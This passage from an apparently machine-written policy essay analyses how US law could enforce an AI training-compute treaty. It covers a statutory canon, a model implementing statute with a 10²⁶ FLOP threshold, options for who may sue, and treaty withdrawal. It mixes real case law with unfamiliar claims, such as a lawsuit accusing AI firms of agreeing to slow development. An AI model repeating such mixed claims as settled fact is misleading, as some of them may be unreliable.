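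The canon can be powerful when there is a suitable statute. In 1987 Congress made it illegal for the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to keep an office in the United States. The government sued to close the PLO's mission to the United Nations in New York, although an agreement between the United States and the UN protected the mission. In 1988 a federal judge refused to order the closure because Congress had not made clear that it meant to override the agreement.

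No existing statute regulates the size of a training run, so courts would have little statutory text to which they could apply the canon. A government lawyer could use the canon to argue that a court should read "any interest" in IEEPA broadly because otherwise the United States would breach clause A. But courts have mostly used the canon to protect people from government action, and using it to expand the President's power over a private company would be harder, especially if some justices thought the case raised a major question. Kavanaugh argued in *Al-Bihani* that courts should not use the canon for international rules that Congress has not made domestic law. That would exclude non-self-executing treaties, for which the canon matters most.

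The canon would be more useful if Congress required a licence for large training runs and said that licences should be granted "in the public interest". A judge could reasonably read that phrase to exclude runs that would put the United States in breach of the treaty. Without such a statute, the canon could at most help a court choose between equally plausible readings of existing law.

### A short implementing statute

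Congress could resolve most of these difficulties in a page or two of statute. The wording below is only an illustration, and a real bill would need longer definitions.

1. **Prohibition.** No person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States shall conduct a training run above the treaty threshold, or conduct a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence, or knowingly keep a model that such a run produced. "Person" includes a company, a university, a state and a federal agency.
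2. **Threshold.** The treaty threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, or another number that the treaty's council adopts and the Secretary of Energy then adopts by rule. In an emergency, the Secretary may adopt the number for up to 120 days before taking public comments.
3. **Licences.** The Secretary may license a training run only if it is consistent with the obligations of the United States under the treaty. The Secretary shall revoke a licence that ceases to meet this condition.
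4. **Penalties.** A person who violates part 1 is liable for a civil penalty of up to five times the cost of the computation used. A person who does so wilfully commits a crime and may be imprisoned for up to ten years.
5. **Inspections.** Treaty inspectors, with a federal escort, may enter a large data centre with the owner's consent or a warrant. A judge shall issue a warrant for a routine inspection if a neutral plan selected the site, and for any other inspection if there is probable cause to suspect a violation.
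6. **Enforcement.** The Attorney General may sue to prevent, stop or undo a violation. No other person may bring an action to enforce this Act.

The 1899 statute behind the Chicago case has much the same structure. It prohibits changes to navigable waters unless the government authorises them, makes violations a crime, and lets the Attorney General seek an injunction.

**Part 1** applies to developers directly, so a court would not have to decide whether clause B is self-executing. The long definition of "person" avoids an argument that Texas made about its buoys. Texas claimed that the 1899 statute's provision on injunctions did not cover states, because the statute's criminal penalties mention only persons and corporations. Ezra rejected the argument, but a state university with a large computing cluster might try it again.

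A prohibition could also protect developers that want to slow down, because a company that stays below a legal limit does not need an agreement with its rivals. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

**Part 2** has an American official adopt each new number, as the Clean Air Act does for faster phase-outs. If a court struck down the Secretary's number, 10²⁶ would remain in force.

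**Part 3** has the same function as Article 21 in *Hamdan*, because it makes treaty compliance a condition of the Secretary's power. The power to revoke licences matters because without it a developer could rely on an old licence after the threshold fell. The Sanitary District tried this with earlier permits, and Holmes thought the argument too futile to need a reply, because the Secretary of War could revoke them.

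Part 4 ties the civil penalty to the cost of the training run because a fixed sum deters less over time. In 2024, Ezra quoted the 1899 statute as still setting a maximum fine of $2,500.

**Part 5** follows the chemical weapons statute, and part 4 creates the crime that a criminal search warrant requires.

**Part 6** names an enforcer. Its second sentence is there because, if the statute were silent on private suits, people could argue over whether Congress had excluded them. The majority in *Armstrong* inferred that Congress had excluded private suits because it gave enforcement to a federal official and because the Medicaid standard was too vague for judges to apply. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is not vague, so a court might not draw the same inference.

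### Changing one phrase

The second sentence of part 6 determines who else can sue a developer, and small changes to it would have large effects.

| Wording | Who could sue a developer | What could still stop them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No other person may bring an action to enforce this Act" | The Attorney General, and perhaps plaintiffs using state unfair-competition law | An argument that federal law displaces the state claim |
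| The same, plus "or an action under state law that rests on a violation of it" | Only the Attorney General | An Attorney General who chooses not to sue |
| "Any person may also sue to stop a violation" | Anyone with standing | Lack of a concrete injury |
| "Any person whose business a violation injures may also sue" | Mainly rival developers | Difficulty proving lost business |

The *Rose* decision exposes a gap in the first wording. A plaintiff who sues under California's law is formally enforcing that law, even if the practice is unlawful only because of the federal statute. If Congress wants the Attorney General to have sole control, it should address state claims expressly.

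The phrase "any person" also allows fewer people to sue than it suggests. The Endangered Species Act uses it in its citizen-suit provision. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), wildlife groups sued over American support for projects abroad that might harm endangered animals. Two of their members had seen the animals' habitats and hoped to return some day. The Supreme Court held that this was not a concrete enough injury, and that Congress could not remove the requirement of a concrete injury by letting everyone sue.

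Congress would need a separate rule for challenges to licences, because it is unclear whether a rival who challenges the Secretary's decision is "enforcing" the Act. The nuclear waste case depended on a provision that lets a "party aggrieved" seek review. Texas and Fasken might have had their arguments heard if Congress had written "person aggrieved".

### If the United States withdraws

The model treaty has no withdrawal clause. Finke notes that, under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. He recommends adding a clause that requires four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long to construct, so the parties would have some time to respond if a country outside the agreement was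 catching up.

American courts would probably not stop a President who withdrew from the treaty without Congress. The Constitution explains how to make treaties but not how to end them. When President Carter terminated a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without agreeing on a reason. Four justices called it a political question. In March 2005, President Bush withdrew from the Optional Protocol that had let Mexico bring the *Avena* case, although the protocol had no withdrawal clause.

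Congress can try to stop a President from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. In 2023 it barred the President from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress. No court has decided whether that restriction is constitutional.

If clause B were the only domestic rule, it would lapse when the United States left the treaty, and a developer could start a larger run the next day. A President cannot repeal a statute, so under the draft above, the prohibition and the current threshold would remain in force after withdrawal. The licensing condition would no longer restrict anything, since the United States would have no obligations under the treaty, and treaty inspectors would lose their role.

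If the treaty ended for the United States but the implementing statute stayed in force, American developers would still be subject to the cap, and they would lobby hard for its repeal. Congress could avoid this by providing that the Act expires when the treaty ends for the United States. But a President could then end the statute by withdrawing from the treaty, without a vote in Congress. If members of Congress think the limit is worth having even without China's participation, they should leave out the expiration provision.

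### The executive or the courts?

The main argument for leaving enforcement to the executive is that a treaty violation is also a diplomatic problem. In the whaling dispute, the Secretary of Commerce had agreed not to certify Japan in return for its promise to end commercial whaling by 1988. A court order requiring certification would have destroyed that bargain. A President might want to overlook a minor American violation while negotiating over a Chinese one, or have secret evidence that would be dangerous to disclose in a lawsuit.

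Private suits would also burden developers unevenly. Rivals could use them to obtain a competitor's training records or delay its next model, and a Chinese developer might face no comparable suits at home. Different judges could also count connected training runs differently. The majority in *Armstrong* gave the risk of this kind of inconsistency as a reason to prefer agency enforcement.

The argument for giving courts a role is that a President may decline to enforce the law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and made the Attorney General responsible for enforcing the law. When President Trump took office in January 2025, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order several times. Two months after the government won the Chicago case, the Secretary of War issued a new permit for roughly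 twice as much water. Other countries would have good reason to doubt an American promise that depended entirely on the current President's willingness to sue.

Judges are also well suited to much of this work. They can determine how much computation a company used, though they could not easily decide whether a model is safe.

The best compromise is probably to let only the Attorney General sue developers, while allowing a rival or anyone else with a concrete injury to challenge an unlawful licence. The President could still decide how to respond to a private violation, but could not authorise a run above the threshold without risking a lawsuit. This would not help if a President refused to act against an unlicensed developer, so Congress could also let others sue if the Attorney General had done nothing within, say, ten days of receiving notice. A longer waiting period would be of little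 use, because the 2 × 10²⁶ run in the earlier example would reach the threshold in about twelve days.
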